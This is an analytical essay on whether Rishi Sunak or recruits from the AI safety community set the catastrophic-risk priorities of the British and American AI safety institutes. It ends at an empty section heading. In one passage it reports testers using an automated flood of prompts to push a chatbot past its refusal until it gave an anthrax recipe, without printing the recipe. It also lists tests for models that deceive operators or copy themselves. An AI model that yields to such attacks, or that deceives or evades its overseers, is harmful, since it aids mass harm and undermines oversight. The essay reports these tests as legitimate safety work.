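# Did political leaders or their recruits set the priorities of government AI safety institutes?

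## What are the institutes' priorities, and what could explain them?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks those models pose. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. The British and American institutes put most of their early effort into catastrophic risk: the danger of mass harm from AI, through biological or chemical weapons, through cyber-attack, or through people losing control of the systems they have built. (At the extreme end lies existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to steer its own future.)

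Governments could have built their institutes around other concerns people had in 2023, such as biased software, faked images, privacy or jobs. One explanation for the focus on catastrophic risk is that the institutes hired people who already worked on it. Before governments took much interest, a fairly small set of researchers, charities and funders, known as the safety community, had spent years on catastrophic AI risk. Much of their money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. The institutes hired some of these people, who may have brought their priorities along. The rival explanation is that prime ministers, presidents and their offices had already settled on catastrophic risk, and the new staff did as their employers wished.

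The answer matters in practice because the institutes' priorities could change with the next round of hiring if staff set them, or with the next election if political leaders did.

### Two institutes, five names

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government of Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, set up in April 2023 on the model of its COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to a PublicTechnology report from the time, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped DSIT as a standalone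 department. His government announced that the institute would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026).

Oliver Ilott directed the institute in its early years. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, as Transformer first reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

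The American institute has been less stable. Elizabeth Kelly was its director under President Biden (THE AI, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). The Associated Press reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that no permanent head has followed (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute's newest name fits a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What’s In A Name?*, 2026).

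| | Britain (UK AISI) | United States (US AISI, later CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | November 2023, from a taskforce of April 2023 | November 2023 |
| Names | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 | AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by November 2026 |
| Parent body | DSIT; from 2026, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
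| Head | Oliver Ilott; Adam Beaumont (interim, in post May 2026); Henry de Zoete (from August 2026) | Elizabeth Kelly under Biden; two short-lived directors in 2026; then the head of the parent institute, acting |
| Budget | £100m at first; £66m in 2025/26; plans for £60m a year to 2029/30 | About $10m a year |

The later British figures come from DSIT's (2025) published spending plans. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. An institute with eight times the money can study more topics, so the two institutes' programmes could differ even if everyone involved held the same beliefs.

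### What the testers do

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, and the same model can then write code, summarise a contract or discuss virology. They don't program in each ability separately, so they have to find out after training what a new model can do. Some abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and harmful purposes. For example, a model that helps one chemist design a drug may help another design a poison.

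In a dangerous-capability test, testers start from a particular harm and measure how much the model helps someone trying to cause it. The AI Safety Institute described three methods in a November 2024 account of its first year. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to assess a model quickly. In red-teaming, experts in a given threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, researchers give people such as novices or computer science undergraduates access to an AI and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task.

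Secrecy complicates the testing because testers usually reach a model through the company's own computers, and they will not type classified knowledge about weapons into them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that can give detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

A model may also contain dangerous information but refuse to share it, so the testers examine its safeguards separately. A New York Times reporter described four British testers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

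Tests like these can find a danger but can't show that there isn't one. Irving told TIME that the science is too weak to rule out all risks, and the institute refuses to certify any model as safe. The AI Safety Institute also reported that its test suites took thousands of hours to build. No institute can devote that much time to every conceivable harm, so the suites it has built are probably the best single record of what its people care about.

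### What an institute is for, and what it does

An institute's stated remit is the purpose given by ministers, orders and founding documents. Its working agenda is the tests it runs, the teams it forms and the grants it gives. Leaders may set the remit while staff set the agenda, so evidence of who set one doesn't show who set the other.

Britain's remit was wide. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which carried a foreword by the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, the government gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced systems, drive basic safety research and help information flow between governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate, or decide which models companies could release. DSIT expected the early tests to cover four areas:

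- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, disinformation and weapons;
- societal impacts, including psychological harm, privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and trust in institutions;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, for instance whether attackers can break their safeguards;
- loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

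An official could have read that list and spent the whole first year on biased outputs without once straying outside it.

The first year went differently. By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models and had test suites for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, model autonomy, safeguards, and societal impacts. It wrote that it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks". Its international work had a similar focus. At a summit Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 28 partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without mitigations, and the text they negotiated singled out chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The institute also funded research on systemic risks, offered a bounty for new tests, and gave away Inspect, its software for running them.

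The agenda leaned towards one side of the remit. Privacy, bias and discrimination were on the 2023 list but are absent from the 2024 account, while manipulation appears in both. The absence is weak evidence on its own, because the account is an anniversary post that ends by inviting job applications, and it could easily have left out a small team working on bias. But TIME interviewed the staff two months later and reported much the same list of tests: chemical, biological and cyber risks, autonomous action, the ease of defeating safeguards, and manipulation of users.

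If leaders wrote the remit and staff filled it in, the staff's influence would show in that lean. But staff may have helped write the remit, even if it appeared under a minister's name. The taskforce had existed for seven months by then, and it had its own head of safety, Nate Burnikell, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Ministers could also see the agenda and controlled the budget, so their silence about it may have been consent.

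### Four explanations

Recruits are the people a government hires, seconds or contracts to build an institute, as distinct from a leader's own political advisers. Critics of effective altruism have argued since 2023 that recruits brought the priorities with them. On this account, few people knew how to test a model for catastrophic dangers, most of them already worried about such dangers, and once in government they wrote the tests they knew how to write. Official thanks give a more favourable version. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung, who led the governance team at the AI company OpenAI before becoming the institute's technology chief, with helping to build its "programme of work". But farewell notices tend to flatter, and Leung could have helped build the programme without choosing its subject. Recruits also came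 from different backgrounds. The New York Times reported that the institute's roughly 100 staff included intelligence officers, who may have worried about dangers such as anthrax without any influence from the AI safety community.

Others argue that leaders imposed the priorities and the technical staff carried them out. TIME calls Sunak the institute's "chief political cheerleader" and presents the taskforce as his project. The Oxford Martin School's biography *Henry de Zoete* credits de Zoete, then Sunak's adviser on AI, with leading the work to set up the institute. Leaders have the power to shape an institute because they decide its budget, name and parent department, and usually its head. But their instructions may lack detail. If a prime minister asks only for "safety", someone still has to choose between working on anthrax and working on biased hiring software.

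The careers of De Zoete and Leung also blur the distinction between leaders and recruits. De Zoete was a leader's adviser in 2023 and now runs the institute. Leung joined as a recruit and later also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The distinction is clear enough to use for 2023, but mostly not for 2026.

Leaders and recruits may also have been responding to a common cause, an outside event or group that moved both, so that neither had to persuade the other. This is roughly the British government's own account. Donelan opened her foreword by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The AI Safety Institute began its first-year account with warnings from world leaders, Britain's cyber agency and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and presented the institute as the government's response. DSIT also argued that a government body should fill the gap in national-security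 testing because only governments hold the secret knowledge it requires, a reason anyone could have accepted, whatever their views on AI. But ChatGPT was a chatbot, and someone had to interpret it as a problem of weapons or control. If the interpreters came from the safety community, the common cause starts to look like indirect influence by the recruits.

The remaining explanation is selection, in which leaders who already worried about catastrophic risk hired people who shared that worry. The staff's beliefs would then match the institute's agenda without having shaped it. People mostly raise this as an objection when someone cites the recruits' known opinions as proof of their influence. Transformer came close to it in judging that Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ "appears to cement" a focus on national security, which implies that the focus was already there. Selection can also work without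 ministers vetting anyone, because the pay filters out nearly everyone who doesn't already believe in the work. Below the senior ranks the institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and the New York Times found that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

Each of these explanations can be true of a different decision. A leader might decide to create an institute, and a recruit might decide that it should test whether AI models help people make anthrax before it tests them for bias.

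### Telling them apart

Political scientists use process tracing to study the causes of events that can't be rerun. The researcher takes a causal explanation, works out which events it requires and in what order, and checks the record for them. In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two kinds of test for this evidence. A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to pass, so failing it rules the explanation out, while passing it shows only that the explanation could be true. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving an explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only a little, since true explanations often leave no such evidence.

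In a hypothetical case, a coastal country sets up a food-testing agency that spends its first year on shellfish toxins and does little work on salmonella. Its head of science, Dr Marsh, wrote her doctorate on shellfish toxins. Did she bring the priority with her?

The claim that Marsh made shellfish a priority has to pass a hoop test: she must have had some dealings with the ministry before shellfish entered its plans. If the minister approved the shellfish budget in March and nobody there had heard of Marsh until June, the claim is false. If she was already giving advice in January, the claim survives, but the minister may already have been interested in shellfish and called her in for that reason. The smoking gun would be a work plan from before her time with salmonella at the top, along with a memo in which she strikes it out and a reply from the minister that he had never thought about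 shellfish but she should go ahead. Most such exchanges happen in person, so a missing memo is only weak evidence against the claim.

Some made-up numbers show the asymmetry. Start with a 50% chance that Marsh brought the priority. Suppose a search of the files would turn up early contact 95% of the time if she did and 50% of the time if she didn't. Bayes' rule (multiply each starting chance by the chance of the evidence under it, then take the story's share of the total) gives:

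- early contact found: 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25), or about 66%;
- early contact not found: 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.25), or about 9%.

Now suppose the memo would turn up 20% of the time if she brought the priority and 1% of the time if she didn't. Starting again from 50%:

- memo found: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005), or about 95%;
- memo not found: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.495), or about 45%.

Any explanation of the real institutes' priorities must fit whether a leader committed to addressing catastrophic risk before or after the recruits arrived. The dates of contracts and speeches can mislead, because people give advice before they have contracts, and leaders often hold a view for months before they make a speech about it.

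Changes of personnel offer another way to test who set the priorities. Britain replaced Sunak with Keir Starmer in 2024 and Starmer with Burnham in 2026, while Irving stayed on as chief scientist and the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. If the agenda followed the prime minister, it should have changed. Continuity is harder to interpret, because a new leader may agree with the old one or may not be paying attention. Staff changes under the same leader are also hard to interpret, because the people who write the tests often stay when the heads leave.

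Institutes in other countries provide more cases to compare, but the cases are not independent. Leung travelled to Australia to meet government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026. Where one institute has copied another, their shared agenda tells us little about whether leaders or recruits set priorities in either country. Later evidence has a similar problem. In November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee what the institute believes about losing control of AI, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Once ministers take their views from an institute, agreement between the two no longer shows which held the view first, so the record of 2023 and 2024 is stronger evidence.

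| If... | Which came first? | Leader changes, staff stay | Staff change, leader stays | Institutes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recruits brought the priorities | Recruits make contact, then catastrophic risk enters the plans | Agenda carries on, even under a new remit | Agenda shifts with the newcomers | Priorities track the background of the staff |
| leaders imposed them | Leader commits, then recruits arrive | Agenda moves soon, with the same staff | Agenda holds | Priorities track the concerns of leaders |
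| a common cause moved both | An event or warning comes before either moves | Agenda holds until events change | Agenda holds until events change | Countries facing the same events converge |
| leaders selected recruits who agreed | Leader commits, then hires people already known to agree | Agenda moves late, after new hiring | Newcomers resemble the people they replace; agenda holds | Leaders' concerns and staff backgrounds vary together |

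Several cells in the table make nearly the same prediction, and no single column distinguishes all four explanations. An agenda that survives an election fits influential recruits and a common cause equally well. The leader's commitment comes first under both imposition and selection, which differ mainly in speed. A minister can order existing staff onto new work within weeks, but replacing them takes a year or more.

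## Why did Rishi Sunak come to worry about catastrophic AI risk?

Rishi Sunak is the first leader to examine in Britain's case because he set up the institute's taskforce in April 2023 and announced the institute itself that October. In March 2023 his government's AI policy was mostly about growth. By October he was telling an audience at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons and that humanity might lose control of it. The timing of events between March and October rules out some explanations for this change and weakens others.

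### What he said, month by month

At the end of March 2023 the government set out "a pro-innovation approach" to regulating AI in a white paper, a document British ministers use to present a policy before they legislate. Existing regulators would apply principles such as safety, transparency and fairness in their own fields, and there would be no new AI regulator. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described ministers as cautious about giving any rules the force of law.

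The white paper mentioned existential risk only briefly. The government planned a central function to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones, and gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do) as an example. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a research programme on AI at Cambridge University, called this encouraging in a response for the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). So somebody in government already thought the subject worth mentioning in March. But including an example in a monitoring plan takes little commitment, and the white paper came from the science department, so the mention is almost no evidence of Sunak's own opinion.

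On 18 May 2023, in Japan for a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, Sunak told reporters that AI needed "guardrails". The Press Association called this a hardening in tone, in a report that LBC ran as *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). The report listed threats to jobs and from disinformation, but not extinction.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's readout, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Most of the rest of the readout concerned opportunities, public services and Britain's fitness to lead an international discussion. In a post that evening, which EM360Tech reproduced, Sunak wrote that they had met to discuss how Britain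 could provide "international leadership on AI". He did not mention the dangers.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it. Sunak reposted it and told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured that the government was looking "very carefully" at the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

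In early June, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of this kind seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. If Sanchez Graells meant the statement itself, the dates don't fit, because Sunak had hardened his tone twelve days before it came out and had discussed existential threats with the company heads six days before. The statement gave Sunak a sentence to quote and may have strengthened a worry he already had.

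On 12 June, Sunak (2023) opened London Tech Week, an industry conference, and said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He promised £100 million for safety research through the taskforce, early access to the companies' models, and an international summit on AI safety. But when someone asked him that day whether he believed there was an existential risk, he didn't say yes. Hughes (2023), in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, reported that he talked first about jobs and misuse by "bad actors", then about "capability overhang", AI researchers' term for abilities that a model already has but its makers haven't discovered. He said this led to talk of "very significant risks that some would call existential".

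In October, Sunak was bolder in private diplomacy than in public. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on the 19th that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" at the coming summit. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) gave his fullest account of the danger to the Royal Society. He listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", the loss of human control. He read out the extinction statement, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this "right now", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

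In these remarks, Sunak reported other people's fears of a catastrophe but never said he expected one himself. He argued that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough, and that leaders should take notice when the developers themselves give the warning. A prime minister can hold that position after reading a few good briefings, without sharing the outlook of the safety community. The position also doesn't settle what the institute should test first. In the same October speech, he promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

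The October speech is also the least useful evidence of what Sunak thought before anyone from the taskforce could influence him. By then he was boasting that he had recruited some of the most respected figures in AI, and some of them may have supplied his examples. Officials with no link to the safety community may have supplied other examples, since the government published its own analysis of the risks the same day, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. His remarks in May are better evidence because he made them before most of this recruitment and analysis had happened.

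### Who raised the risks on 24 May?

In January 2025, TIME published the best-known account of the Downing Street meeting, twenty months after it took place. After a polite conversation about AI and the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why the executives had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

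In this account, the worry came from the politician and the industry had to explain itself, as one would expect if leaders set the priorities. But the declaration must be the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. When Sunak reacted to the statement, he told broadcasters that he had met the company heads "last week", so the meeting came first.

The account could still be accurate. The organisers can't have collected hundreds of signatures in a morning, so the executives may have signed before the meeting, and somebody may have shown No 10 the text. In that case, someone outside government must have told Sunak's office about an unpublished document written to make leaders worry about extinction. If the anecdote is literally true, it suggests that people who feared catastrophe had access to Downing Street by 24 May, and that Sunak's question at the meeting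 was partly the result of their work.

It seems at least as likely that the two sources merged separate conversations. The government kept negotiating with all three companies over access to their models in the following weeks, and Hassabis appeared beside Sunak on 12 June, so Sunak had plenty of chances to ask an executive about the statement after reading it. Someone recalling that spring almost two years later could easily have misremembered him asking the question at the earlier, famous meeting.

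The detail about the declaration therefore deserves little weight. The broader claim that Sunak brought up the risks has some support, because he had been calling for guardrails since 18 May and the readout confirms that existential threats came up. But the readout doesn't identify who mentioned them first, and almost anyone in the room would have had a reason to remember it as Sunak. His staff would want him to have the credit, and the companies would not want to seem to have frightened him into a policy.

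TIME also reported that he invited the three executives to a safety summit that Britain was planning for November. If he invited them on 24 May, the government had already decided to hold a summit about the dangers of AI when the extinction statement appeared. That would be better evidence of his initiative than the question about the signatures. But the readout contains nothing about a summit, and Sunak announced it only in June.

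### Who could have persuaded him?

Sunak publicly credited the developers. He cited the "pioneers" in June, and in October he said that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of the danger. It is easy to see why this would impress a politician, since companies rarely call their own products a threat to humanity. (Sceptics answer that such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, and may bring rules that large companies can meet and small ones can't.)

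The roundtable on 24 May came too late to explain Sunak's change of tone on 18 May, but it could explain how he moved from discussing jobs and disinformation to existential threats within a week. Altman and Amodei may have had little contact with him before it. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' new jobs, found that the roundtable was Sunak's only meeting with Anthropic, apart from large events where he may have come across the company (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025). Hassabis had more opportunity to speak to Sunak. Hughes describes him as a government adviser on AI, and his company was based in London. If one of the three reached Sunak before the G7 summit, it was most likely Hassabis.

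Liam Booth-Smith was Sunak's chief of staff throughout his premiership, from October 2022 to July 2024, and had previously advised him at the Treasury, according to the Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*. A chief of staff decides what reaches the prime minister's desk and which of his interests become government programmes, so Booth-Smith could have passed on warnings about AI or kept them from Sunak, whatever he thought of them. His background was in politics and government, with no obvious connection to the AI safety community.

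Henry de Zoete's role before the meeting is less clear. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes his job as Sunak's AI adviser as a civil service post and dates it to 2023 and 2024, without giving a starting month. He left with the government in July 2024. If he started after 24 May, he can't have prepared Sunak for the meeting as his AI adviser, though he had sat on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020 and could have talked to people in Downing Street at any time. His background was far from academic research on extinction. He had been an adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and then founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers. He probably mattered more after the meeting, when he led the work on the summit and the institute.

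James Phillips, another former No 10 adviser, had left by October 2023, when Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, cited an article by him in the Spectator. Phillips argued that the AI taskforce had a harder job than the vaccine taskforce on which Sunak modelled it, because governments did not agree that AI was a big risk at all. He plainly followed the subject closely, and former advisers usually know whom to contact in government. But an article from October is poor evidence of what he told anyone in April or May.

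Two think tanks with roots in the safety community also had access, and presented a paper on frontier regulation to No 10. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works on extreme risks, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. They were closely connected, as CLTR's head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was also a GovAI affiliate. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* lists *Frontier AI Regulation* among her publications, and GovAI (2023) reported that several of its own researchers helped to write it. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for regulating the most capable models because they could endanger public safety, which is close to how Sunak's government came to see the problem.

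The timing is a problem for this explanation too. Some of the paper's co-authors, writing in Lawfare, date it to July 2023, by which time Sunak had met the executives, promised the £100 million and announced the summit. The think tanks could have talked to No 10 well before they published, and Sunak's wording is weak evidence that they did. The Lawfare article says the paper introduced the term "frontier" AI models, yet Sunak was already talking about "the frontier labs" on 12 June. He might have picked the word up from a draft, but he might equally have got it from the companies, or a speechwriter might have chosen it. "Capability overhang" is slightly better evidence, because politicians don't come up with that phrase on their own. Someone who knew the field had been briefing him by 12 June, but it could have been a company, an official or a think tank.

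None of these people was a recruit hired to build the institute. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak chose that summer to chair the taskforce, credited him with "a bold vision" for AI safety in the UK government press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, but press releases generally contain such compliments. If the safety community influenced Sunak in May, it did so from outside, through executives and think tanks.

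### Did events change, or the lobbying?

Haydn Belfield, who has worked on AI policy at CSER, argues that the lobbying stayed the same while events changed. He has a good case about the lobbying. People in Britain had worried about catastrophic AI risk since about 2012, when DeepMind's progress began to impress them. In 2014 the government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by two Oxford researchers, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, in his annual report. In it, Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued that policymakers had to take account of "low-probability, high-impact risks" that could cause humanity's premature extinction. The white paper used nearly the same phrase nine years later, and Sunak used the same reasoning at the Royal Society. Officials who plan for floods and pandemics also think this way, so the resemblance doesn't prove that either drew on the chapter.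 After all that time, the advice had led to only a few words about existential risk in a plan for monitoring.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in AI development. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, resigned from Google to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. The Press Association cited growing concern about ChatGPT and Hinton's departure as context when it reported Sunak's harder tone on 18 May. These events all happened before Sunak met the executives, so the timing fits Belfield's explanation but not one based on the extinction statement.

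But some of those events were lobbying campaigns, including the letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement, which its organisers kept to one sentence and took to the most famous names in the field. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced his summit in June, with the statement fresh in their minds. The safety community was giving much the same warning as in 2014, but it had found better-known people to deliver it, and a chatbot that millions of people had tried made it easier to believe. Belfield knows the community from the inside, so he is well placed to judge how long it had been trying, but he also has some reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody captured a prime minister.

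Other leaders read the same news, so events don't explain why Sunak in particular responded so strongly. His background was unusual for a prime minister. He told the committee that vetted his Anthropic job that he had worked in finance for 14 years, including investing in technology companies, and had taken a business degree at Stanford, in Silicon Valley. As chancellor he had doubled the number of AI scholarships. He was probably more willing than most politicians to believe the heads of three AI companies when they told him that something important was happening.

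### What else did he stand to gain?

Sunak had other reasons to take up the subject. The best documented is that he wanted a global role for Britain. On the day of the meeting he promoted international leadership and did not mention the risks. On 30 May, with the extinction statement in the headlines, he spoke of Britain's "leadership role". He was due in Washington the following week to pitch Britain to President Biden as the natural hub for global AI rules, apparently with limited success, according to Sanchez Graells. On 12 June he said that he wanted Britain to become "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Nearly all of his statements that spring included this theme.

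A wish to lead doesn't fully explain why Sunak chose catastrophic risk, since Britain could have tried to lead on biased algorithms or copyright. Catastrophic risk suited a middle-sized country without much power over the big companies, because a dangerous model could do harm across borders and somebody had to bring governments together. The European Union was already writing detailed rules for everyday uses of AI, and Britain would have struggled to compete with those from outside the EU. This focus also let Sunak promise action without regulation. In October he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and offered a body that would test models instead.

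That offer also suited the technology industry. A company that feared regulation could accept a government that wanted to examine its models and had promised not to change the law for now. Sunak told his London audience that he wanted to give innovators the best reason to choose Britain, and that his was "a government that gets it". In October he argued that leadership on safety would bring jobs and investment.

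Sunak also had a domestic audience. Heale reported that some people in No 10 thought technology could win him political points, because he talked about it fluently and other politicians didn't. Heale also thought Sunak liked being the man who tells people hard truths. His Royal Society speech fits this, since he began by saying that the easy speech would have been about opportunities. It is harder to tell whether he was already thinking about a legacy. By 2023 his party was far behind in the polls, which might have made a lasting institution more attractive to him or left him less time to build one.

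Someone who cared only about these advantages would probably have made more of the danger in public, where it got him headlines, and less of it in private. Sunak did nearly the opposite. He told the public to sleep soundly, and put diplomatic effort into getting other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm" in a summit text that few voters would ever read. That is some evidence that his worry was sincere, but not strong evidence, because a host also needs his summit to produce something, and a shared statement about the danger was the obvious choice.

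### What he says now

In a 2026 interview with Elliott for the magazine The House, published as *Rishi Sunak On AI*, Sunak said a prime minister can have only "a handful of personal priorities" to push through government from Downing Street, and that everyone in government has to know what they are. He thought AI should be one of about three.

If he is right, a prime minister's personal interest decides whether a project like the institute gets money and protection. The prime minister would also have little attention left for the details, so someone more junior would have to choose the tests.

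His description doesn't quite fit his record. The five priorities he announced in January 2023 were inflation, growth, debt, hospital waiting lists and small boats crossing the Channel. AI wasn't one of them, and at London Tech Week he presented it as part of the growth priority. The committee on former ministers' jobs did write that AI had been "a significant priority" of his time in office and called him "the driving force" behind the summit. But it wrote this as background to a decision about his next job, and had no reason to investigate who had influenced him.

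Sunak also says little about catastrophe in the interview. He regrets not speaking to the country more about the economic change that was coming. He worries that jobs will disappear faster than new ones arrive, and says the bigger risk for Britain is failing to embrace AI quickly enough. Someone who read only this interview would learn that he cared a great deal about AI, but not that he had once quoted a statement about human extinction to the Royal Society. The interview is consistent with Sunak having always been interested in AI and having seen catastrophic risk as the pressing part of the subject in 2023, though his concerns may also have changed over the following three years, especially as the technology was changing too.

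His current employment is another reason for care. Since 2025 he has been a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies he met in May 2023, and he also advises Microsoft. He told the committee that his pay from Anthropic would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded, and that Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in the hope of a job, and barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office. Elliott nonetheless describes him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay".

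Sunak's job at Anthropic can't have affected what he said in 2023, two years before he took it. But it does give him a reason to remember that year in a way that suits the company, which has built much of its reputation on taking extreme risks seriously. Giving his pay to charity removes the financial motive but not any loyalty he feels. Booth-Smith, who was his chief of staff, has a similar conflict of interest as Anthropic's head of external affairs. The two should know better than almost anyone how extinction got onto the agenda, but they now work for a company whose chief executive was at the May 2023 meeting. Briefing notes from April and May 2023 would be better evidence than anything either of them might say today.

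## Did Britain's taskforce turn to catastrophic risk before or after its recruits arrived?

Between April and September 2023 the British government published three quite different accounts of its AI taskforce's purpose. In April ministers mostly wanted it to build up British AI and get the technology into public services. By September it was preparing to test whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyber or biological attack. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, started in June, and most of the researchers came after him. The shift towards catastrophic risk should therefore appear after June if the recruits introduced it, and at least partly before then if they only carried out the prime minister's wishes.

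Sunak redirected the taskforce's money to safety research before he announced a chair, but the government named particular dangers for the taskforce to work on only after the recruits were in place.

### From public services to biosecurity

The government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its defence and foreign policy strategy. It announced the budget on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers said they would spend the money on public service procurement and on infrastructure for foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They expected the first trials in public services within six months, and talked about quicker diagnoses, more time for teachers and higher productivity. They also wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities, meaning its own AI expertise and systems.

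The April plan also included safety, in the sense of product safety. Donelan, the science secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise "the safety and reliability of such systems" so that people and businesses would trust AI enough to use it. Nobody in the announcement mentioned weapons or loss of control. Only Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, brought up national security. techUK's *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists Faculty among the taskforce's partners.

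When the government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, its description of the taskforce no longer included trials in public services. The government now called safety research "a key focus" for the months before the planned summit. The taskforce would examine the risks of AI and help develop international safety standards. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan, still talked about growth, and nobody yet named a specific danger.

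On 7 September, in the first progress report of the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that a model approaching human ability at writing software could increase the threat of cyber-attack, and that one better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. He also announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested how well models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Twelve days later ministers told Parliament, in a statement that Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces, that the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluation. But they still described the £100 million as a way to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

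Two of the three documents are ministerial press releases, while Hogarth wrote the third, the September report, in the first person, partly for researchers he hoped to hire. A press officer has little reason to discuss bioweapons, so the September report might have been more specific even if nobody's priorities had changed. But the difference in format can't explain the switch from public services to safety research, which happened between the two press releases.

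### Who was there when the money moved?

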